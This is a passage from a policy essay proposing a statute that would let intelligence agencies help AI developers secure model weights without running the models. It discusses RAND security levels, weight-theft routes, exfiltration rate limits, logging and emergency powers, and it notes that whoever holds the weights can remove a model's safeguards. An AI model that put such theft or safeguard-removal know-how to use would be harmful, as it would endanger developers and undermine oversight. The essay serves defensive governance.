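The NSA seems to have started using Anthropic's most powerful models without first having to defend them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it considered too dangerous for general release, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. According to news reports that Lin cited in her ruling, the NSA was deploying it around the middle of that month, when the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was supposed to be removing Anthropic's products.

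In June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, says the purpose was offensive operations. Сизов (2026), in a Ukrainian account of the same report, *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, says it is unclear whether the agency was using the model or the engineers in actual hacking. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department already allowed offensive cyber operations, so such use would not necessarily have broken them.

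On June 23, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency's offices had lost access to the newer model. The export controls were also in force that week, but the headline links the loss to the blacklisting. A government that can pressure a developer in several ways at once can evidently disrupt its own access to the developer's models.

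An assist-but-not-use rule is designed for cases where the agency's engineers go to the developer. Here the developer's engineers went to the agency to help it use the model, so limits on what visiting NSA staff may do with a model would not have applied.

### Binding only the helpers

If Congress prohibited NSA engineers from running any model whose weights they help protect, a colleague in another office could still log in to the same model under a purchase contract. That would be acceptable if the developer had sold the access freely and knew roughly what it was for. But the blacklisting and the export order show that a developer may face severe consequences for refusing. The rule would not relieve that pressure, because it would restrict only the engineers, and the pressure would come from the Defense Secretary or the Commerce Department.

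Extending the ban to the whole agency would close the gap between offices, but it would also forbid purchases that the developer and the public might welcome, such as buying a model to find flaws in government software. The NSA might then choose to stay a customer rather than help with the defense. Even an agency-wide ban would leave other departments free to buy the model, test it or restrict its sale.

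What the defenders learn may be as useful to the government as running the model. An engineer who checks a developer's defenses will find weaknesses in them, and in June the Commerce Department shut down two models because of a report of one weakness. If defenders are allowed to pass on whatever they find, a developer has a reason to keep them away from the parts of its system that most need their help.

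## Sorting the work of defending AI weights into help and use

A developer would have less reason to keep government defenders at a distance if it knew in advance which of their jobs counted as help and which as using its model. No statute or court has drawn that line for AI. But security researchers have described in some detail what it takes to protect a model's weights, so we can sort the jobs one at a time.

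### Why a company might want a spy agency's help

The standard description of how to defend AI weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed about 30 experts for it, including six government specialists in information security. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and defines five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

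| Level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations, of which the top countries can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most |

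A company can reach the lower levels with good commercial products and careful habits. At SL4 it can no longer trust software or ordinary hardware at the most sensitive points, and it needs four independent layers of security in case some fail. SL5 requires eight layers. Except when the model is serving users, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody gets near them unsupervised. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

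The agencies' main advantage is their knowledge of how attackers work. The best state hackers may use methods years ahead of public research, so a company that has read only public research doesn't know what it is defending against. An agency that regularly breaks into foreign networks has a much better idea.

But RAND's experts disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state. If either group is right, a developer that lets an agency in takes on a risk for little benefit. Most later work assumes that neither group is right. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, expects companies at SL4 and SL5 to need advice and support from their own country's intelligence agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security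 Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

Decision-makers from AI labs are already working with national security leaders on a standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), in a project described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of one of the project's leaders, the task force wants labs to be safe from state attacks by 2028.

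Developers are not close to that yet. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered criminals, employees and state programs that attack many targets at once, but not states that devise new methods. Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard later. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he said no incident had prompted the delay.

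The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also predicts that securing hardware supply chains and buildings will take years, so a developer that wants an agency's help with either would have to ask well before it needs the work finished.

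### Eight jobs and the access they need

The table sorts the main defensive jobs. The last column is an inference from the Posse Comitatus Act cases and from the security measures that RAND recommends.

| Job | What the agency needs access to | Help or use? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Nothing at the developer | Help |
| Staff vetting | Names and personal records | Help, if the developer makes the decision |
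| Hardware and facility advice | Building plans, equipment lists, perhaps a visit | Help |
| Physical guarding | The site, but no login | Help |
| Attack exercises | Whatever a real attacker could reach, including the weights | Unclear |
| Network monitoring | A continuous feed of traffic and logs | Unclear |
| Incident response | Administrator rights on infected machines | Unclear |
| Model testing | The running model, sometimes without its safeguards | Use |

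Threat warnings are the easiest case. An agency that learns from intercepted messages that a foreign service is targeting a developer can warn the developer, much as the Air Force captain in *Hartley* pointed out a suspicious plane.

An agency can help vet staff by checking names against records that employers aren't allowed to see, without touching the AI developer's computers. But if it could veto hires, it would help decide who runs the model. RAND's list of attacks includes "candidate placement", in which a spy service gets its own person into a job, and an agency that vets staff would be well placed to do the same.

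Agencies probably have the most knowledge that companies lack when it comes to buildings and hardware. For example, computers leak faint signals that a listener nearby can sometimes turn back into data, and few private engineers have had to stop a state from listening. An adviser can also do harm without using the AI system. RAND lists hidden entrances that someone has deliberately built into a product, and a dishonest adviser could recommend such a product and later get in through the entrance.

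Guards need keys to the building but don't need access to the model. They could still seize it, and RAND includes "military takeover" in its list of 38 attacks. RAND focused mostly on foreign thieves, but it warned that weights would be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating at home. The Army's surveillance of civilians in the 1960s, which led to *Laird v. Tatum*, suggests that this warning could apply to the United States.

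The unclear jobs are hard to sort because the same access would let an agency either help defend the weights or use them. In an attack exercise, a friendly team plays the thief. At SL4, RAND wants such teams to keep trying to steal the weights, and a government team that succeeded would then have the weights, which an assist-but-not-use rule should keep from it. A developer can avoid this fairly easily by having the team steal a decoy file of the same size, filled with random numbers. The team would take it out by the same route, but it would be worthless to whoever had it.

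How to classify network monitoring depends on what the agency watches. Records of which machine sent how much data to which address can reveal that weights are leaving, without showing what anyone asked the model. But at SL3 and above, RAND also recommends watching for malicious queries, which means reading prompts, many of them from ordinary customers. An agency engineer who reads those prompts is watching the public, even without running the model. That looks more like Logan's scan in *Dreyer* than like the captain's radar.

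Incident response is the hardest of these jobs to confine. Responders usually need administrator rights, and early in many investigations they copy an infected machine's disks and memory for later study. If the machine was running the model, that copy may contain the weights. The responders could leave all such copies on the developer's premises. They seldom need to run the model to check whether somebody has altered it, because they can compare the hash value of the weights with one recorded earlier. If the repaired model needs a trial run, the developer's staff can type the prompts. These limits are workable in ordinary conditions but much harder to insist on while a foreign intelligence service is inside the network.

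Any of these helpers may also give someone else a way in. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company announced its limited release, through access that Anthropic had given an outside contractor. The account does not suggest that the group took the weights, and the group could reach the model without them.

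### Which court test carries over

The tests from the Wounded Knee trials can be applied to these jobs by putting "use the model" in place of "execute the laws".

Under the active-use test, an agency uses a model if it runs the model itself. This sorts most of the table quickly, but the test needs two additions. Copying the weights must count as use, because the copier can run the model later. Directing the model through somebody else must also count. For example, an agency uses the model if it gives the developer's staff a list of questions about a foreign ministry to put to the model and collects the answers, even if its own people type nothing.

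The pervasion test measures how far the agency's presence spreads through the developer's operations. It would work badly at SL5, where RAND calls for protection equivalent to what the government gives its most closely held secrets. Agency staff might have advised on the building, approved the chips, vetted the engineers and studied the logs. Judge Urbom could easily have had a reasonable doubt about such a company, even if nobody from the agency had ever sent the model a prompt. The test would therefore forbid help where a developer needs it most. It does detect dependence, which the active-use test misses. Dependence is worth checking from time to time, but it shouldn't decide whether the help was legal.

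Here the compulsion test would be whether the agency gives orders that the developer must obey. It is more useful for deciding which agency should help than for catching silent use. According to Stanton, Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. A regulator may well need that power. But a developer will find it hard to turn down advice from an agency that can shut down its product, so the agency with engineers inside the company should probably not have that power.

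The active-use test carries over best, mainly because a developer can check it against records of who did what. To decide whether an agency's presence had "pervaded" a company, a judge would have to weigh hundreds of small facts, and another judge could reach a different answer.

### Testing a model means running it

Model testing fails the active-use test because testing a model means using it. A tester may type exactly the same prompt as an attacker, with only the purpose being different. The military purpose doctrine also depended on purpose, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

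Yet pressure is growing for more testing and closer access. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and proposed requiring them by law. It also proposed mandatory tests of frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, carried out by government agencies, outside organizations they license, or both.

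Giving an evaluator "roughly employee-like access" matters a good deal for an assist-but-not-use rule, because employees of a frontier developer can often run its strongest models for all sorts of work, and the evaluator might be able to do the same. The danger is mostly carelessness if the evaluator comes from a nonprofit, but an evaluator on loan from the NSA gives the agency a user inside the company, however honest that person is.

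AI companies can give outside testers deep access to their models without involving a security agency. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models. METR could also see the models' raw written reasoning, which companies often keep from customers. The companies had agreed to this pilot, so it's weak evidence of how they would treat testers they hadn't chosen.

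Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a confidential draft bill that relies on independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Using independent evaluators keeps intelligence officers away from the model, but as in financial auditing, an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

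The obvious civilian alternative is the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is in poor shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying another outlet's story, reports that three of the center's senior officials will answer to the White House science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

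Critics quoted by ABC News worry that politics will influence the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. A separate worry for an assist-but-not-use rule is that the National Cyber Director's job is national cybersecurity, not measuring AI models. A testing center under that office may find it harder to refuse when somebody asks what else the model can do.

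There is still a decent argument for involving security agencies, because someone who has never seen a real state cyberattack may not recognize when a model describes a new one. But the agency's experts could write the test questions and grade the answers while civilian testers run the model, roughly as Navy ships carry Coast Guard officers who make the arrests. The graders would still see dangerous answers, but they could not choose the next question on the spot, which removes most of what makes access to a model useful.

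Testing is therefore best classed as use that the law expressly allows, not as help. If lawyers call it help, an agency can stretch that word, as OLC stretched "search" when it concluded that soldiers may open car trunks without "searching" them. An express exception requires someone to write down who may test, for what purpose, and what happens to the answers.

### Defending a model with the model

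In the other, newer hard case, the best available tool for finding an intruder in a developer's network may be the model that the intruder came to steal. Frontier models can now do difficult security work on their own. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a standard set of hacking problems. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got through a complex practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute.

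Suppose agency engineers think an intruder has been inside the network for weeks. They have a huge volume of logs, which the model could read overnight, but a strict rule would stop them from using it to do so. A simple solution is for the developer's staff to run the model and give the engineers what it finds. This would delay a single search by perhaps an hour.

Help and use are harder to separate when the model works as a permanent guard, reading logs around the clock and closing off suspicious connections by itself. Somebody has to decide what it looks for and when it may act. If the developer's staff write those instructions and can switch the model off, the agency can receive its alerts without using it. But if agency engineers adjust the instructions every day because they know the attackers better, they are directing the model, even if their reasons are defensive. A rule could require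 a developer's employee to approve each change, though how much that protects anyone depends on whether the employee understands what they are approving.

A model that searches for weaknesses also produces findings that an agency could use. At SL5, RAND recommends actively looking for zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about yet. Developers run much of the same software as everyone else, so a zero-day found in a developer's operating system while defending its weights would also give access to computers in foreign ministries and hospitals. The agency could report the flaw so that the maker fixes it, or keep quiet and exploit it. Exploiting it would not break a rule against running the model for the agency's own purposes, because the search was for the developer's benefit. This gap seems more serious than the question of who types the prompts. A ban on running the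 model does not close it, so the rule would have to cover what the agency may do with the results.

### How this differs from soldiers and police

Prompting a model is easier to hide than making an arrest, because the person arrested always knows about it. Logan's scan came to light because it ended in a trial. If an agency asks a model to rank foreign officials by how easily someone could bribe them, the officials don't find out, and the developer finds out only if it sees the logs.

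The police can also return borrowed equipment, and then they can no longer use it, as happened when the Army got its armored carriers back from the marshals at Wounded Knee. An agency that has copied a model, however, can return the disk and keep another copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for security research, adds that many of a model's safeguards are part of its weights, and that whoever obtains the weights can remove those safeguards.

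A thief would still need hardware to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites a recommendation from the Chinese company Moonshot to run its Kimi K3 model on groups of at least 64 specialized chips. Needing that many chips could stop a small criminal gang, but it would hardly stop the NSA.

Some of what defenders take away is in their memory rather than in a file. A later RAND study finds that the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, are far harder to contain than weights. An engineer who spends six months inside a developer will learn some of these things by doing the job, and no court order can make the engineer forget them. An agency that wanted to build its own model might value that knowledge more than a copy of the developer's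 model, which will be out of date in a year.

The most important difference may be how many people have to cooperate. A government that wants to police a city with troops needs thousands of them, and some may refuse, talk to a reporter or object, as General Sherman did over MacArthur Park. That reluctance could reinforce the 1878 law, but there may be no similar check on AI, because one operator with a capable model could do work that once took a building full of analysts. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, reading a million messages of about 75 words each would cost at most about $500.

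A model's refusals can partly substitute for a soldier's reluctance, but only while the developer controls the weights. An agency with its own copy could train the refusals away, which is one more reason for a rule to treat copying the weights as seriously as running the model.

### What computers make easier

In other ways, limits on using a model would be easier to enforce than limits on using soldiers. A developer can record every prompt, who sent it, when, and what the model returned. RAND recommends logging all sensitive interactions with the weights from SL2 upward, and protecting the logs in hardware at SL4 so that an intruder cannot quietly erase them. No army keeps such a complete record of what its soldiers do. With these logs, a dispute over whether an engineer was repairing a server or questioning the model would depend on a list of prompts rather than on what people remembered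 months later. The agency must not have sole control of the logs, because they would then protect only the agency.

A developer can also make some violations physically difficult. A soldier can arrest someone even when the law forbids it, but an engineer can copy weights only as fast as the equipment allows. RAND suggests hardware that limits how quickly data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the device lets out one megabyte a second, a full copy takes about 23 days, which gives somebody time to notice. The experts argued heatedly about this measure, and some thought it would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.

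Other controls separate repairing a machine from reading what is on it. Starting at SL3, RAND recommends that staff reach the weights only through narrow software interfaces that make copying hard, with several people approving the most sensitive steps. Confidential computing goes further by keeping data encrypted in memory so that even a technician who runs the machine cannot read it. In 2024, RAND considered it a major improvement but not ready for production use.

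These controls don't depend on trusting the agency. An agency engineer who is given a badge becomes an insider, so the measures that stop a dishonest employee also stop a dishonest engineer from the agency. A developer that had reached SL5 would supervise everyone who came near the weights, including its own chief executive, and could let NSA engineers in on the same terms.

Developers at SL3 need the agencies' help to build the controls that would keep the agencies within their limits. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, and says that government involvement is probably necessary but carries its own risks. During those years, agency staff would have the most work to do inside the companies while the tools for monitoring them were weakest, and the engineers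 who installed the controls would also know how they worked.

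## What a rule for AI models would have to say

Until developers have those controls, keeping a visiting agency within its limits would have to depend mostly on the law. Nobody seems to have published a draft of an assist-but-not-use rule, so the clauses below are new. They are based on what has worked in the Posse Comitatus Act and its companion statutes, with changes meant to fix what has not.

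The rule would need to be a statute. A president can depart from an executive order without telling anyone, and a developer that relies on a contract may lose its government business for enforcing it. Congress passes few laws now, but it has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year, and members can add provisions to those more easily. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends this route. Knott's ban became law similarly in 1878, as a rider on the Army's budget.

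### Eight clauses

| Subject | Draft wording | What it copies or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Any federal body that helps protect a model, its contractors, staff it lends to others, and anyone acting on its instructions | Repairs the Act's list of armed services, which omits the NSA |
| Forbidden acts | They may not run the model, copy its weights, alter it, or get someone else to do so for them, whatever the reason | Copies Bogue's list of active policing; repairs the undefined phrase "execute the laws" |
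| Permitted help | They may give only the help on a list in the statute, at the developer's written request | Copies the 1981 statute; repairs its catch-all clause |
| Labels | A new place, employer, job title or description does not make a forbidden act lawful | Repairs the rewording of requests in Los Angeles |
| Emergencies | They may run the model at the developer's site for a short, fixed time, subject to a judge's review | Repairs the Insurrection Act's lack of a time limit |
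| Records | The developer logs everything they do, and an outside body keeps a copy | Repairs the Act's dependence on evidence the military holds |
| Penalties | Officials who knowingly order or commit a violation face prison, and a court can order deletion of whatever they took | Copies the Act's personal liability; repairs its reliance on prosecutors |
| Lawsuits | The developer, its staff, agency staff who refuse, injured individuals and states may sue | Repairs the Act's lack of a right to sue |

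The 1878 Act named only the Army, and Congress did not add the last of the other services until 2021. A rule that defines a security agency by what it does would avoid that problem. It would also still apply to the agency's engineers when they are on loan to a civilian department, whereas the Justice Department treated military lawyers on such loans as exempt from the Act.

A rule that binds the whole agency is difficult to apply to the NSA, which may also want to buy the model it is defending. The rule could let the agency keep using anything it bought before the defensive work began, but make it wait six months after the work ends before buying more. The length is arbitrary, but the wait is meant to stop a developer from negotiating a sale with the people who are keeping a foreign intelligence service out of its network. The rule should also forbid the agency to make its help depend on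 a purchase.

The rule's list of forbidden acts omits qualifiers like "for its own purposes" because an agency can always describe its purpose as security, and an outsider can rarely disprove it. A log, however, shows whether somebody ran the model. Without such qualifiers, the rule also forbids some harmless acts, such as typing one test prompt after a repair.

An agency's use of a model through somebody else is harder to define. In its August 2026 opinion on border arrests, the Office of Legal Counsel quoted dictionary definitions of "use", including "to derive service from", from *Smith v. United States* (1993), a Supreme Court case about a man who tried to trade a gun for cocaine. That definition would cover an agency that has the developer's staff put its questions to the model, but it would also cover one that receives an alert from a model guarding the developer's network. The list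 of permitted help therefore has to specify that the agency may receive findings about the intrusion itself, and that it must report any software flaw it learns of to the software's maker and not exploit it.

The rest of that list could sort defensive jobs as the previous section does, with the same conditions, such as using decoy weights in attack exercises. The list would also allow named civilian testers to run the model.

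The statute on protecting military property, 10 U.S.C. § 2672, offers a partial model for choosing those testers. Before giving anyone the power to make arrests, the Secretary of Defense must find that the person's duties require it, that they could not do the job as effectively without it, and that training for it exists. The Secretary may designate people by category as well as by name, but an AI rule should allow designation only by name, because a category can grow to include a whole office.

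A closed list will go out of date as attackers change their methods. The Secretary of Commerce could add items by published regulation, and each would lapse after one year unless Congress adopted it in the next defense bill. Congress has mostly expanded the list of help the military may give the police, so the AI list would probably grow too, but the additions would be public.

The clause on labels is mainly an instruction to judges. If the government made a data center part of a military base, as it did with land on the Mexican border, a judge would still ask only whether the agency had run the model. The clause would not help much if nobody brought a case.

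### Records, penalties and lawsuits

When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard testimony about the oral exceptions in Los Angeles, the government objected that they were privileged legal advice. The objection failed because the government had itself introduced evidence about its lawyers' advice, a mistake that a better-prepared government would avoid. The AI rule should therefore make an exception valid only if it is in writing and the agency has sent it to the intelligence committees of Congress. A soldier or engineer who received an oral exception would then know that it was invalid.

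Forethought proposes that the government log all its use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a body like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret wiretaps. Government contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning the company keeps no record of the prompts or the answers. The rule would have to override such terms for any model the agency is helping to defend. If only the agency held the logs, it could classify them and delay their release for years, so the court should receive its copy directly from the developer.

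Outsiders may not even know an agency is involved. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Congress and reporters would at least know to ask questions if they could see an annual public count of how many developers each agency had helped, without the developers' names.

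Unlike the Act, which punishes whoever "uses" the troops, a rule for AI would have to cover the operator as well as any official who gave an order, because one engineer can copy a model without orders. It would also need a civil remedy, because a court can order a copy deleted without a prosecutor, and a pardon does not cancel that order. The time limit for bringing a case should start when somebody discovers the violation, since it could go undiscovered for years.

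Two bills to reform the Insurrection Act would let individuals and state or local governments sue over its misuse: the U.S. Senate's *Insurrection Act of 2025* (2025), which has 20 sponsors, and Representative Omar's *CIVIL Act*. In the American Law Institute's *Principles for Insurrection Act Reform* (2024), however, a group of lawyers and former officials advised Congress not to add a provision for judicial review. They thought courts could probably deal with particular issues under existing law, and noted that the Supreme Court defers heavily to the president on whether to invoke the Act. Their advice doesn't carry over well to AI, because there is hardly any existing law for a court to apply.

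Even with a right to sue, a plaintiff would still need standing. The best plaintiff might be an agency engineer who lost a job for refusing to copy the weights, because that injury would not be speculative. Even a successful suit may come too late. Lawfare makes this point about troops at polling places, where the deployment has already happened by the time a court rules. An emergency request to a judge who already has the logs would be faster than an ordinary lawsuit.

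### Who declares the emergency

Most attacks would not require an exception, because the developer's own staff can run the model for the agency. The exception is for emergencies, such as when the intruder has locked the staff out, the agency suspects that the engineer running the model works for the intruder, or managers refuse to act while the intruder steals the weights. The table compares three ways of deciding whether such an emergency exists.

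| Design | Cost in a fast attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The president's finding is enough | Minutes | Nobody else has to agree, and nothing ends the emergency |
| A judge must agree first | Hours, perhaps a day | The weights may be gone before the judge decides |
| The power expires unless Congress votes | None at the start, but the agency could lose access during a long defense | The agency can do a great deal before the deadline |

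A presidential finding is quick, but it is how the Insurrection Act works now. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force. He expects AI to make the problem worse, because constant AI-assisted attacks could justify a permanent emergency. The surveillance set up to stop an attack would stay in place even if the attack ended within 48 hours.

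Rozenshtein also describes a hypothetical attack in which waiting for the president's approval would take too long. A foreign AI probes the electrical grid, and within three minutes Cyber Command's own AI has disrupted the attacker's military networks under instructions that officials approved in advance. The president learns about it hours later. An agency might want the same kind of standing permission to take over a developer's model. If the rule allowed that, the president's finding would no longer be a decision about a particular attack. The rule should require a human official to sign a finding that names the attack and the model.

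Requiring a judge's approval first has the oldest precedent. President Washington obtained a judge's certificate before he sent the militia against the Whiskey Rebellion. How much an intruder could steal while a judge decides depends on how fast the developer's hardware lets data out. At one gigabyte a second, an intruder could take two terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes, probably before anyone could reach a judge. At one megabyte a second, as in the earlier example, the intruder would have about 4% of the file after a full day, and part of a model's weights is usually not a working model. Limiting outgoing data therefore allows time for a slower and more careful legal process.

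The judge would also need a security clearance and technical advice, and would hear only from the agency unless the developer could appear too. A judge told at midnight that China is stealing a frontier model will probably approve the agency's request. The requirement might still be worth having, because the agency's lawyers would have to write down their reasons and could be caught if they lied to the court.

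Automatic expiry is the most popular reform among critics of the Insurrection Act, though they disagree about the deadline. Senator Blumenthal's office says in *Blumenthal, Padilla and Schiff Introduce Legislation to Limit Unchecked Presidential Authority* that the Senate bill would require Congress's approval after seven days. Representative Omar's office proposes 14 days. The American Law Institute group would allow up to 30, with a report to Congress within 24 hours and a fast-track vote on renewal.

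Those deadlines are too long for AI. Soldiers have to stay in a city to control it, so a deployment that ends after a week has limited effects. An agency that ran a frontier model for a week could read many millions of messages, and it could copy the weights within hours. A deadline of a few hours or days would suit AI better, but Congress could hardly debate a classified intrusion and vote in that time.

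A combination would probably work best. The head of the agency could sign a finding and start immediately. The agency would have to inform a judge and the intelligence committees within 24 hours, and the power would end after 72 hours unless the judge extended it. After seven days it would end unless Congress voted to continue it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act similarly lets the attorney general approve a wiretap in an emergency and apply to the court within seven days.

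According to the Brennan Center, Goitein and Nunn's plan for the Insurrection Act would specify which actions are authorized during a deployment and which are not. The AI clause should do the same, allowing the agency to run the model on the developer's machines but never to copy the weights, because the agency could keep a copy after the deadline. The clause should also require that an emergency exist, not just that an official consider one to exist. The CIVIL Act would delete the words "the President considers" from the Insurrection Act for this reason.

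### An intrusion, step by step

Suppose the NSA sees a foreign intelligence service receiving data from an AI developer's server in California, which stores the weights of the developer's newest model. The NSA calls to warn the company. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve the call, because warnings are on its list of permitted help, but the agency's own lawyers might object that the call could reveal how the agency found out.

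By morning the company has confirmed the intrusion and sent a written request for help, which names the affected machines and sets an end date two weeks away. Six NSA engineers arrive and get administrator rights on those machines, and a company employee sits beside each engineer. The engineers may copy disks for study, but the copies stay in the building. If an engineer asks for access to a machine that isn't on the list, the employee can refuse, and the company can end the visit at any time. An engineer whose supervisor orders a copy of the weights can also refuse, and the statute would protect that engineer's job.

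On the second day the team asks to run the model, because it could trace the intruder's path through three weeks of logs overnight. The team's engineers may not type the prompts themselves for any reason. A company employee may run the model on the logs and give them whatever it finds about the intrusion.

A drafter could easily miss that the team's best clues about the intruder may be classified, and that under this arrangement the employee would have to put them into the prompts. The company therefore needs a few people with security clearances before the attack starts, because a clearance can take months. If it had no cleared staff, it would be at fault, and the agency would have a decent argument for using the emergency clause.

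The model traces the stolen data to a server abroad. The team leader suggests asking the model to find a way into that server, to see how much the intruder took and perhaps delete it. Many people at the company might want this too, but breaking into a foreign computer isn't on the list, and the agency would be using the model through the employee. The NSA may attack the server with its own tools, or with a model it had already bought for such work. The employee at the keyboard could object, and if they went along, the court would have the prompt in its copy of the logs.

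If the team found that the intruder had an accomplice among the company's engineers, the company would first have someone else operate the model. The head of the agency could sign an emergency finding only if nobody at the company was trustworthy. The NSA engineers would then run the model themselves, and a judge would know by the next day.

On the twelfth day the intruder is gone, and the team asks to keep a login to the model in case the attack resumes. The request is realistic, since the NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all" AI models, and the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

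Under the rule, the agency could not keep its login, because the login would let it run the model. It could continue to receive records of unusual network traffic if the company made a new request with a new end date. The company could not waive the ban. This is meant to reduce the pressure on the company to agree, since the same agency might by then be examining its next model before release, and few executives would want to offend it. If the login stayed active, the agency's inspector general, the judge with the logs, an employee or the state of California could object.

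The engineers would still leave with what they had learned about the company's methods. The rule could bar them from the agency's own AI projects for a year, but that might make good engineers reluctant to volunteer.

### What a clear rule could do for the people inside

Supporters of such a rule could argue that it would work mostly by shaping what people inside the agencies consider normal. The officers at the June 2025 Army briefing already knew what federalized troops could not do. An NSA engineer has no comparable rule for AI models. If a supervisor asked for a copy of a model's weights "for the investigation", a cautious engineer might feel uneasy but could not cite a rule against it.

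Refusals can matter a great deal. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. Refusing is easier for someone who can point to a law, and easier still for someone who has a lawyer's support. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, calls the military's legal corps essential to national security and wants Congress to protect it. The agencies' civilian lawyers would need similar protection, because they would have to tell a director that keeping the login is a crime.

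The rule might also lead to more help, as Congress hoped its 1981 list would. Without the rule, a developer that fears losing control of its model to the NSA might call the agency a week late, which is a long delay during an intrusion.

### What it would cost the defense

People who worry most about foreign spies object that the rule would slow down the best defenders. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have already told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. Some officials might reasonably say that the agency protecting such a model should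 know it as well as possible.

Having an employee type the prompts would usually add little delay. The delay would be longer if an expert needed to make many quick attempts, changing the question after every answer, or if the developer had only two or three cleared employees and needed all of them to repair its servers. Forethought accepts that safeguards on government AI may slow its adoption, and considers this a serious drawback because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

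A more general worry is that a government kept away from frontier models might know too little about them to notice that it needed to restrain AI development. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain it, for example because the necessary hardware spreads or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. The point of no return may be impossible to recognize, so Barnett recommends acting early to keep the option open.

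Under the rule, the government could still regulate, inspect or stop a model, and civilian testers could still tell it what a model can do. So Barnett's concern is mostly a reason to give the civilian testing center enough money and staff. The center currently has too little of both, which makes the objection stronger than it should be. If Congress passed the rule and left the center as it is, the government might know less about frontier models than it does now.

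### A government or a company that wants control

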